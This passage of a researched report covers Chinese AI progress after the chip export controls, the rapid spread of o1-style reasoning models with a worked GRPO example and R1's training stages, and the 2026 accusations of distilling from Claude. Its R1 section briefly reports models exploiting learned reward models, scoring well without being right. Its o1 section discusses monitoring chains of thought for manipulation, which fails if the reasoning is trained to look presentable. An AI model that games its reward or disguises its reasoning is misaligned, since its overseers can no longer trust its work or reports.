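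Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, also pointed to the restrictions in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves, saying that money had never been the company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. This is good evidence that he felt the shortage but weaker evidence that it shaped V3. In the same interview, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven, he gave another motive for original research, saying that China would always be a follower if it did not close the gap between originality and imitation.

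DeepSeek's own figures suggest that the slower NVLink mattered less than the engineers' account implies. The main bottleneck was the InfiniBand network between machines, which the export rules did not restrict and which runs at the same speed in Nvidia's H100 servers. DeepSeek limited each token to four machines to reduce traffic on that network. It calculated that the slowed NVLink connections inside the machines could have carried the data for 13 experts per token without extra communication overhead, and V3 used only eight. A company training V3 on H100s would have met much the same delays between machines, and DualPipe would have helped it too.

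A company whose main problem was slow links between chips would have had little reason to choose a mixture-of-experts design with experts spread over 64 chips, since that design creates most of the traffic. The design reduces the amount of arithmetic, which suits a developer with little money as well as one with few chips, whatever the export rules allow.

The 8-bit work is even harder to credit to the restrictions. DeepSeek attributes the low precision of the running totals to Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, which includes the H100, so American developers who wanted to use 8-bit arithmetic had to solve the same problem. Nvidia built support for small scaled groups into its next generation of chips.

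Most of the methods also came from published research. DeepSeek cites work on mixtures of experts from 2017 and 2021 and on 8-bit training from 2022. It also trained V3 to predict one additional token ahead at each step, which gives the model more to learn from the same text, and credits the idea to a 2024 paper by Gloeckle and colleagues. The main exception is multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with V2 in May 2024.

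Mistral, which faced no chip export restrictions, released Mixtral a year before V3. By the figures in *Assembly of Experts* (2025), Mixtral uses 28% of its parameters for each token and V3 about 5.5%, so DeepSeek took the known idea of using only some parameters per token much further than Mistral had.

Chip scarcity may have influenced which published methods DeepSeek adopted and how far it pushed them, even if it did not produce the methods. Meta could read the same papers but decided against a mixture of experts for Llama 3.1, a choice that required more than 20 million extra chip-hours. Meta had enough chips to supply them, while DeepSeek would have needed well over a year on the chips it used for V3.

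Amodei denied that V3 was unusually efficient, calling it "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve." He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months before he wrote, so he expected an equally good model to cost three to four times less by then. He judged V3 to be somewhat worse than Sonnet, which he estimated would lower the cost by about another factor of two, and concluded that a model costing eight times less would be normal. For example, an eighth of $40 million is $5 million, close to DeepSeek's figure. He also wrote that export controls were not the main factor behind DeepSeek's innovations.

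The reasoning is sound if his inputs are right, but they are all his own estimates, and he did not disclose what Sonnet cost. He was also competing with DeepSeek and arguing for stricter controls, so he had reasons to find V3 unremarkable. He also offered a comparison that can be checked without private figures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, outscored it on almost every benchmark at about a tenth of the price. This and OpenAI's much cheaper GPT-4o indicate that American developers with free access to chips were also becoming more efficient.

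How efficient V3 looks depends heavily on the model it is compared with. V3 used about 11 times less compute than Llama 3.1 405B, which was only five months older. If training costs fall fourfold each year, the expected difference over five months is less than twofold. But Llama did not use mixture of experts, a published technique that saves a lot of compute, so any model that uses it looks good beside Llama. Sonnet is the better comparison for judging whether DeepSeek had moved ahead of the industry's methods, and V3's efficiency looks about normal next to Sonnet's. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the restrictions shaped some of V3's engineering, but poor evidence that they made DeepSeek more efficient than the leading American companies.

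DeepSeek's decision to build language models may owe more to OpenAI than to the export rules. An unnamed source told AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had not appeared. The company was then looking for something important to do and was considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design. This is only one person's account, but it describes the demonstration effect more directly than most evidence from this period.

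### How many chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which were only part of its stock. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated the full stock at about 50,000 Hopper-generation chips. Amodei repeated the figure and added that nobody could be certain it was true. He had said in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, and in the essay he corrected this to a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s.

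DeepSeek could buy H800s legally in 2023 and H20s after that, but any H100s it had were probably smuggled. Nvidia said DeepSeek's work fully complied with the export controls. Amodei saw this mix of chips as a sign that the controls were working, reasoning that a company with easy access to smuggled chips would have bought only H100s.

If the figure is right, training V3 used about 4% of DeepSeek's chips for two months. That would have left plenty for experiments, so DeepSeek would not have been short of chips. Amodei estimated that the major American companies had only two to three times as many. However, the total overstates DeepSeek's training capacity because it includes H20s, which are slow at training and better suited to running finished models.

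DeepSeek's engineering is a clue to which chips it trained on. A company with tens of thousands of H100s would have had little reason to train its main model on slower H800s, or to write low-level code for them. DeepSeek also used some of its H800s to serve users. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes how it does this, with groups of 32 chips to read a request and groups of 144 to write the reply. DeepSeek therefore probably had many more chips than the 2,048 in its report, and relatively few of them were good for training.

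### What the rules have changed

V3 is weak evidence of the 2023 rule's effect, because DeepSeek had probably bought its H800s before the rule took effect and could use them for years. Amodei argued that the controls were never meant to stop a few tens of thousands of chips. He thought smugglers could hide a billion dollars of trade but not a hundred billion, and he expected the controls to matter once frontier models needed far more chips than DeepSeek had.

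Differences in training compute have since become very large. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, lists the training runs that used the most compute in 2025. The largest American run, for xAI's Grok 4, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That was about 33 times as much as the largest Chinese run, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Qwen3-Max also used less compute than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished pretraining in 2022.

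If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, as in the calculation for GPT-4's rivals, a developer with 1/33 of the leader's compute should reach each capability level about 16 months later. Chinese developers have trailed by about half that on average. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that something besides compute helped Chinese developers, such as better methods, more effective post-training or copying.

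Export restrictions may not be the only cause of the compute gap. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion, although another estimate for China was $98 billion. Chinese companies may have spent less because they could not buy the chips they wanted or because they had less income to spend. Luong attributes some of China's efficiency research to limits on compute, but leaves open whether China relies on open models out of necessity or preference.

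Renting chips abroad offers a cleaner test because the rules changed suddenly. In late 2026, after a scandal involving Nvidia and the cloud company Megaspeed, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware relays a Bloomberg report that data centres in Asia then had idle chips, and a Reuters report that Zhipu AI, the company behind the GLM models, had allegedly delayed releases because it had lost access to chips. The idle chips are better evidence than one company's delay, which could have other causes, because they suggest that Chinese customers had been using a good part of those data centres. If so, some of the Chinese models that arrived close behind American ones in 2025 may have depended on chips that never entered China.

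A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that a lack of chips and good data had led some Chinese companies to train on Claude's answers because it was faster than building their own infrastructure.

The remaining option is Chinese chips. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's CUDA tools to Huawei's open-source equivalent, and developers were already running finished DeepSeek models on Huawei hardware in 2025. Training models on it is harder. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT performs 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, about half as many as the H800 that Nvidia sold to China in 2023. On 4-bit numbers, it is about 17 times slower than Nvidia's new Rubin chip. Huawei is closest to Nvidia in link speed, which the 2022 rule restricted, at 2 terabytes a second against 2.6. A developer could therefore make up for slower computation by linking many chips, if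 Huawei can manufacture enough of them.

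## OpenAI's o1 and the reasoning models that followed

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, 25 days after V3. R1 followed OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had published the scaling laws behind GPT-4 but kept o1's training method secret. The reasoning models are therefore a better test than the GPT-4-level models of whether a developer can protect a lead through secrecy.

### Seven releases in 165 days

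OpenAI introduced o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Six other developers released reasoning models over the next five and a half months.

| Model | Developer | Date | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
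| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 17 February 2025 | 158 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

The first three were previews or experimental versions. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, o1-preview solved 44.6% of the problems and the finished o1 solved 74.4%, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). *Kimi k1.5* (2025) reported 50% for Alibaba's QwQ and 77.5% for Moonshot's own model, k1.5. On this test, QwQ had caught up with o1-preview in November, and k1.5 with o1 in January.

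DeepSeek was the first to show a rival to o1, even though Google and Anthropic had more chips and Anthropic had been hiring engineers from OpenAI. Neither advantage seems to have determined who was first, although Google or Anthropic may have had a model ready earlier and held it back.

Zheng (2025) reported in *Chinese AI Firms Debut New LLMs to Rival OpenAI's Powerful O1* that Moonshot launched k1.5 slightly more than an hour after DeepSeek launched R1. The close timing is not very surprising, because both companies had been working on reasoning for months and had a reason to launch before the Lunar New Year holiday at the end of January. Moonshot had already shown a mathematics model, k0-math, in mid-November. Neither team could have read the other's report before finishing its own model, so unless their staff talked privately, whatever the two methods have in common came from earlier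 papers, from o1 or from the nature of the problem.

### What was in print before o1

Most of the ingredients of a reasoning model were public well before September 2024. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large models solve more problems when the examples in their prompt include the intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. In May another paper showed that adding "Let's think step by step" to the question gave much of the same benefit. A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes, so a longer answer lets it calculate more and keep partial results in the text. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, suggested thinking of o1 as a specialized extension of chain-of-thought prompting.

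Prompting can only elicit reasoning steps that a model is already able to write. The Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), which researchers at Stanford and Google published in March 2022, trained the model to write better ones. The model attempts many problems, trains on the attempts that end in the right answer, and then repeats the process. When it fails a problem, the training program gives it the right answer and it tries to write steps that lead there. STaR needs a list of correct answers, but not thousands of human-written solutions.

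OpenAI published a different approach, process supervision, in May 2023. Hunter Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step of a model's solutions as right or wrong, then trained a second model to do the marking. This "process reward model" was better at picking the best of many solutions than a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right.

In February 2024, DeepSeek introduced a reinforcement learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang et al., 2024). The team first continued pretraining a 7-billion-parameter coding model on data that included a large collection of mathematical web pages. Applying GRPO then raised the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

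Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, published a related result in August 2024, a month before o1. The commentary page *o1* (2024) quotes the finding that a model given more computing time while answering can outperform one 14 times larger on problems where the smaller model already has some success.

Before o1, nobody had publicly shown how much these methods could improve a model's performance. GRPO had added about five points on MATH, whereas o1 beat OpenAI's ordinary model, GPT-4o, by 65 points on AIME.

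OpenAI itself benefited from published methods and from researchers changing jobs, and it employed some of the people behind this earlier work. Its credits for o1 name 21 "foundational contributors", including Wei, who had moved from Google, and four people who had worked on the process-supervision paper.

### What OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld

On launch day, OpenAI published separate articles on o1's training method and the two preview models, a safety report and documentation for programmers, according to the Interconnects newsletter post *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*. In the article on the method, OpenAI attributed o1's ability to large-scale reinforcement learning that taught the model to use its chain of thought. It said the model learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when it got stuck.

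The same article had two plots of o1's AIME score against computing power on a logarithmic scale. The score rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning in one, and rose with more time spent on each answer in the other. OpenAI also published o1-preview's complete chains of thought for several difficult problems, so rivals could see what a good chain of thought looked like.

OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the rule for giving rewards, the training problems or the size of the model. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users and showed them a model-written summary instead. It said that, for safety, it wanted to be able to read the chains for signs that a model was manipulating people. This works only if training has not taught the model to make its chains presentable, and OpenAI did not want to show unpolished chains to the public. It also cited "competitive advantage".

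These disclosures left outsiders to guess how o1 was trained. CSET reported that observers thought o1 had learned from human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning, as in OpenAI's 2023 paper. *o1 a technical primer* set out four hypotheses, following a talk by Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter. OpenAI might have trained the model on its attempts that reached the right answer, as in STaR. It might have rewarded individual steps, searched through many possible continuations as game-playing programs do, or trained the model on examples of mistakes followed by corrections. The primer favoured reinforcement learning without explicit search.

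o1 got its highest AIME score, 93%, when OpenAI had it write 1,000 answers to each problem and ranked them with a learned scoring function. OpenAI's entry for a programming olympiad also used a learned scoring function to choose which programs to submit. OpenAI may have added scoring and searching only for the tests, but a reader of these published results could reasonably conclude that they were central to o1.

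Leaks gave rivals more useful information. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on reasoning under the code name Strawberry, and a Reuters source compared the method to STaR, which was described in a published paper. A rival who believed the report could have started from that paper two months before OpenAI announced o1.

### How GRPO works

GRPO is the best-documented part of the method for training reasoning models, because DeepSeek described it in 2024 and used it again for R1. It has the model answer the same question several times, then makes its better answers more likely and its worse ones less likely.

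Suppose the question is to add up all the positive whole numbers below 100 that are divisible by 7. The correct total is 735. The model writes four answers, and a program compares each final number with 735 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. GRPO then calculates how much better or worse each answer did than the group, which it calls the advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

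With one right answer out of four, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Final answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 735 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 637 (left out 98) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 105 (forgot to multiply by 7) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 742 (added 7 too many) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The training program now adjusts the parameters to make the model more likely to write the whole text of the first answer, including its reasoning, and less likely to write the others. The rarer outcome always gets the larger adjustment. If three of the four answers had been right, for example, each right answer would have had an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, there is nothing to compare, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which uses a variant of GRPO, discards such groups.

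To keep the model from changing too much at once, GRPO uses a ratio, which is the probability of an answer under the adjusted parameters divided by its probability under the parameters that produced it. The program maximizes the average of this quantity over all answers:

min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage) − β × drift

The clipped ratio stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, the correct answer in the example earns no further credit once the model has become 1.2 times as likely to write it. The drift term measures how far the model has moved from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the term's weight.

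In practice, the program applies the ratio to each token separately. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the team raised ε to 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage because lower values stopped many tokens from contributing to learning. The team also set β to only 0.001 and replaced the earlier copy with the current model every 400 steps, so the model had a lot of room to change.

GRPO is a modification of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. Alongside the language model, PPO trains a second network, usually about as large, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. This network uses a lot of memory, and the prediction is especially hard for reasoning models, which often start with a wrong approach and later correct themselves. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of this network.

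GRPO probably mattered less than its fame suggests. When DeepSeek compared it with PPO on the MATH benchmark, PPO did considerably worse with the usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025) argued that the rewards and the data are the key, and that many of the smaller details are interchangeable. If so, GRPO saved DeepSeek memory and tuning time, but a rival with plenty of chips could have used PPO instead.

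### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning alone

DeepSeek's most informative experiment was R1-Zero, which skipped the usual training on example answers. The team started from the pretrained V3 base model and instructed it to write its reasoning between two markers before giving an answer. A program used fixed rules to reward mathematics answers that matched a reference, code that passed test cases, and correct use of the markers.

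The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every training step, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, slightly above the 74.4% OpenAI had reported for o1. Its answers also grew longer throughout training, although the training did not reward length, and it began to use the word "wait" much more often as it rechecked its work.

The starting score helps to explain why this worked. If every problem were equally hard, a model with a success rate of 15.6% would get at least one of 16 answers right, and so have something to learn from, on about 93% of problems. A model with a success rate of 1% would do so on only 15%. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly says that V3 had been trained on enough mathematics and code to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to pick out.

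This suggests that the reasoning models appeared when they did partly because several developers reached GPT-4's level during 2024, and the method becomes useful at about that level. Those developers would have been ready for it at about the same time even if OpenAI had announced nothing.

Reinforcement learning may have made the model use habits it had already seen in pretraining, rather than discover them by itself as DeepSeek describes. V3's pretraining text included many worked solutions, and DeepSeek found that some of the web pages contained answers by OpenAI's models.

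### The four stages of R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese mid-reasoning. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes these stages as alternating between learning from examples and reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek first made a few thousand examples of readable reasoning by having R1-Zero answer questions, keeping the correct and legible answers, and having people and V3 rewrite them in a conversational style. R1 learned to say "I" at this stage, whereas R1-Zero had tended to say "we". DeepSeek warns that the vivid style reflects its engineers' choices and does not mean the model has human-like intelligence.

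The second stage was reinforcement learning with rewards set by fixed rules, similar to R1-Zero's training. DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning easier to read but the results slightly worse. The training data included about 80,000 questions with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, science and logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check.

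In the third stage, the model trained on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were correct answers to reasoning questions, most of them generated by the model from the second stage, and the rest covered writing, translation and other general tasks. The last stage mixed questions with checkable answers and ordinary requests. Separate reward models judged the responses to the ordinary requests for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used these reward models only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that training with them for longer taught the model to exploit their weaknesses.

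The table gives the scores after each stage. GPQA consists of hard science questions, and ArenaHard uses GPT-4 to judge answers to users' requests.

| Model | Last training stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 75.8% | 53.6% |
| R1, stage 1 | A few thousand examples | 59.0% | 66.1% | 77.0% |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning on checkable questions | 74.0% | 70.7% | 73.2% |
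| R1, stage 3 | 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 75.6% |
| R1, final | Reinforcement learning on all kinds of questions | 79.8% | 71.5% | 92.3% |

Most of the work that turned R1-Zero into R1 made the model more pleasant to use. R1-Zero already scored about as well as R1 on AIME and better on GPQA. A rival that wanted only the reasoning ability would have needed a strong pretrained model, problems with known answers, a working reinforcement learning program and enough chips to generate millions of answers.

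### Kimi k1.5's different algorithm

Moonshot used the same general approach with a different algorithm. It first trained its model on selected examples, some of which it made by generating several answers to a problem and keeping the correct ones. It then applied reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the final answer.

The k1.5 algorithm is a form of mirror descent, an optimization method that discourages large changes in any one step. In each round, it tries to maximize the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model that began the round. The next round starts from the resulting model. Like GRPO, the algorithm has the model write several answers to each problem and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward.

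In the example above, k1.5's method would give the correct answer a weight of 0.75 and each wrong answer a weight of −0.25, because it does not divide by the standard deviation. It keeps the model close to where it started with a penalty that grows with the square of the change in an answer's log-probability, rather than with clipping.

DeepSeek let R1-Zero write up to 65,536 tokens per answer late in training, while Moonshot, according to The Decoder, penalized overly long answers to keep its model efficient. Moonshot's k1.5 could also read images, which R1 could not. Anyone could download R1's weights, but Moonshot had not released k1.5's.

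These differences make it unlikely that one team had the other's code or that both worked from the same leaked document. Both methods subtract the group's average, but this is weak evidence of a connection. Moonshot could have read about GRPO in February 2024, but comparing a result with an average is a much older technique in reinforcement learning.

### Two methods that neither team kept

Both reports reject tree search and step-by-step reward models, techniques that many outsiders had expected o1 to use. In tree search, a program considers many possible next steps, estimates which look promising and explores those further. Game-playing systems such as DeepMind's AlphaGo work this way.

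DeepSeek tried tree search and abandoned it. Chess has a few dozen legal moves each turn, but a language model can choose from many thousands of tokens at each step, so the number of possible paths grows far faster. Tree search also needs a good estimate of how promising a half-finished solution is, and DeepSeek could not train a reliable model to provide one. Moonshot likewise concluded that an effective reasoning model did not need tree search or such estimates.

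A process reward model has a related weakness, because its score is only an estimate. A model that trains against it for thousands of steps will find reasoning that scores well without being right. A program that compares a final answer with 735 is much harder to exploit. Moonshot also argued that judging only the outcome leaves the model free to explore, since a wrong step that it later corrects can still be part of a good solution.

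*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that DeepSeek had itself used a learned reward model for DeepSeekMath. The model came from Math-Shepherd, which judges a step by how often solutions that continue from it reach the right answer. For R1, the team instead used fixed rules to reward reasoning tasks, explaining that neural reward models were prone to exploitation in large-scale training and took a lot of compute to retrain.

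DeepSeek and Moonshot may have abandoned the same methods in the same months because of their own failures or because of hints from OpenAI. DeepSeek's description of what went wrong supports the first explanation. But hints were also available. OpenAI's article mentioned reinforcement learning on chains of thought but not tree search, and o1's published chains read like one continuous attempt with corrections. *Kimi k1.5* cites OpenAI when it introduces reinforcement learning on chains of thought, so Moonshot was at least aware of the direction. An employee of another Chinese developer told Zheng that the two models followed o1's general direction but might not use identical techniques.

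### How independent the followers were

On 28 January 2025, Mark Chen, listed in OpenAI's credits among the leaders of the o1 work, congratulated DeepSeek in a post on X. He wrote that DeepSeek's paper showed it had "independently found some of the core ideas" that OpenAI had found on its way to o1.

Chen knew how OpenAI had trained o1, so his statement is good evidence that the methods were alike. He had no direct knowledge of how DeepSeek had developed its methods, so "independently" can only be his reading of the paper. He credited DeepSeek with finding "some" of the ideas without saying which it had missed, and his compliment reminded readers that OpenAI had been first. In the same week, OpenAI told journalists it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which is in tension with the compliment.

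The credits for R1 give his statement some support. All 11 people who wrote the DeepSeekMath paper are also on the R1 paper, nine of them among its 18 core contributors. DeepSeek therefore had a team already using reinforcement learning to teach models mathematics seven months before o1. None of the names spelled out in the R1 paper appears in OpenAI's credits for o1, so R1 does not appear to be the work of people who had left the o1 project.

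But DeepSeek was working toward a result it knew was possible, and the first version of the R1 paper began by crediting o1 with introducing the idea of improving answers through longer chains of thought. In Merton's terms, R1 is closer to an informed rediscovery than to an independent one. The public record does not establish when DeepSeek switched from reward models to fixed rules, or when it first trained for thousands of steps. The V3 report mentions an internal version of R1 in December 2024, which shows only that the work was well under way by then. Chen's word "independently" is accurate if DeepSeek made the switch before September 2024, but if it did so after reading OpenAI's article, o1 contributed more than encouragement.

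Moonshot's staff have been more open about this. Flood Sung, who worked on k1.5, wrote on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu that the company had known for over a year that long chains of thought were effective. A colleague had trained a very small model to do arithmetic on long numbers by writing out every step, with striking results. Moonshot still prioritized models that could read long documents, partly because long answers are expensive to produce. Moonshot changed its priorities after o1 appeared.

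An interested party gave this account after the event, but it does not flatter Moonshot, which had a promising result and failed to pursue it. The account is among the clearest evidence of a demonstration effect in these three years, because Moonshot already had the idea and o1 showed that it deserved a large share of the company's staff and chips.

In 2026 some commentators went further and argued that OpenAI had given the method away, because the announcement named the technique, plotted the gains from using more of it, and included samples of the result. Interconnects considers the plot for training time more important than the one for test time, because a developer can easily get better scores by running a model for longer, but showing that reinforcement learning keeps improving it is "the real foundational result". A smooth upward trend is very useful to a research director deciding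 how to allocate chips.

However, the article did not explain how to train such a model. If it had, DeepSeek would hardly have spent time on tree search, and careful readers would not have needed four hypotheses. According to Interconnects, researchers had been "staring at potentially misleading blog posts" until R1. OpenAI revealed that the approach worked and roughly what it looked like, but the followers had to find the reward rules, data and training settings themselves. They did so in two to five months, so those details cannot have been very hard to find for teams with strong base models.

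DeepSeek disclosed much more about R1 than OpenAI had about o1. It published the algorithm, rewards, settings and weights together, and other researchers began repeating the result on small models within days.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In June 2024, three months before o1, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the leading companies' approaches would diverge. He argued that the companies had been so similar because the best techniques were public, and that they were now keeping new ideas to themselves. Developers were running short of fresh text to train on, and he thought that some would find a way around the shortage while others got stuck. He also expected open-source projects to find it much harder to compete.

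The reasoning models are close to the case he had in mind, because OpenAI found a way to improve models without more text and kept the method secret. Six developers nevertheless had reasoning models within half a year. R1 was at most 130 days behind on Epoch's index, and its weights were free to download. By his reasoning, OpenAI should have pulled away and open models should have fallen furthest behind.

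Aschenbrenner's forecast seems to have gone wrong mainly because he assumed that the important ideas would be new. One defence of it is that he also assumed the secrets would be kept. He warned that the American companies' poor security would leak key breakthroughs to China within one or two years unless they improved it, and the Reuters report on Strawberry shows that information did leak from OpenAI. But nobody has shown that DeepSeek or Moonshot obtained o1's method by theft, and they had little need to, because STaR and GRPO had already been published.

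A second defence of secrecy is that it gave OpenAI a longer lead than the release dates suggest. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had made progress on a project called Q*, whose model could solve school mathematics problems. If Q* was an early form of o1, as many people in the field assumed, R1 came about 14 months after that report and even longer after the work itself. Most of that delay passed before OpenAI announced o1, which might mean that hiding a result protects a lead much better than hiding only the method. But the models of 2023 may have been too weak for the method to produce anything like o1, in which case OpenAI did not have much of a lead during that time.

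Aschenbrenner's forecast also covered the coming years, so a single case from the first seven months cannot settle whether he was right. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google led Epoch's index between early 2024 and June 2026, which fits a weaker version of his forecast, though all three had far more computing power than most of their rivals.

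## Copying from rival models: the claims and the tests of them

A developer that can train on a leading model's answers does not have to rediscover the methods behind that model. Within days of DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had trained on a rival's answers in this way. By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the American government had between them accused eight Chinese companies of doing so.

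Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that academics commonly distill companies' models for research and that most people regard this as legitimate. The accusations concern competitors that collect models' answers without permission. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' answers to build rival models, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

A teacher model can write answers for the student to imitate, and it can also grade the student's own answers to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. A Reuters report in The News International described distillation as this kind of grading. A grade may be a few words long and a worked solution several thousand, so a count of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the student learned unless we know what the exchanges were for.

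### What the accusers published

In late January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation, which it suspected was by DeepSeek. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and its main partner, Microsoft, had blocked accounts in 2024 that they believed to be DeepSeek's. OpenAI did not publish the number or topics of the questions sent from these accounts.

OpenAI took the accusation to a committee of the House of Representatives on 12 February 2026. In a memo titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", it accused Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to take American capabilities, according to Mahmood, who later testified to the same committee. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek was using the results to train the next generation of R1, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). The memo was therefore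 largely about R1's successor, although OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after R1 came out.

Anthropic published the first detailed numbers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), posted on 23 February. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000, which is less than 1% of the total. Fortune (2026) reported that the campaigns focused on what Anthropic considers Claude's main strengths, including reasoning, programming and tool use.

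MiniMax is the best documented of the three cases. Anthropic noticed its campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary customer behaviour.

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, also accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" in a memo to federal agencies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reported that Anthropic then accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a further 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

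On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory (2026) on the distillation of American models by Chinese developers. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu) of extracting "billions of tokens" from American models since at least late 2024, and called distillation the core of these companies' development. Two days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger counts than those of February.

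| Published | Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | 13 million | Not stated | – |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | 3.4 million | Not stated | – |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | 150,000 | Not stated | – |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million | May to July 2026 | 1.6 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | 23 million | May to July 2026 | 250,000 |
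| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | 860,000 |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 200,000 |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 20,000 |

The September counts add up to about 190 million. They include part of the campaign that Anthropic had already attributed to Alibaba, so adding the 28.8 million would count some exchanges twice. The counts also cover periods of different lengths, which distorts the ranking. Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. At that rate, DeepSeek would have made the 150,000 exchanges from the February count in a little over four hours.

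Not all these exchanges became training examples. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the replies as their own models' work, saving at least some of them for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Programming agents also send many requests for a single task, perhaps dozens to repair one bug. The 190 million exchanges could therefore have produced far fewer useful examples.

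### Interests and denials

Each accuser had something to gain. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models that compete with the Chinese ones, and the agencies belong to the government that wrote the export controls on chips. Anthropic also supports those controls and used its February post to defend them. It argued that people were wrong to see the Chinese companies' progress as evidence that the controls had failed, because the advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models".

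Outsiders cannot check the counts, because the account records behind them belong to Anthropic and its partners. But Anthropic has acted on its claims by adding protections against distillation, which the Hindustan Times reported might cost it about 5–7% of its revenue. That is a lot to give up just to support a lobbying position. It seems very likely that large-scale distillation took place in 2026. The accusers have published much less about how far the Chinese models benefited from it.

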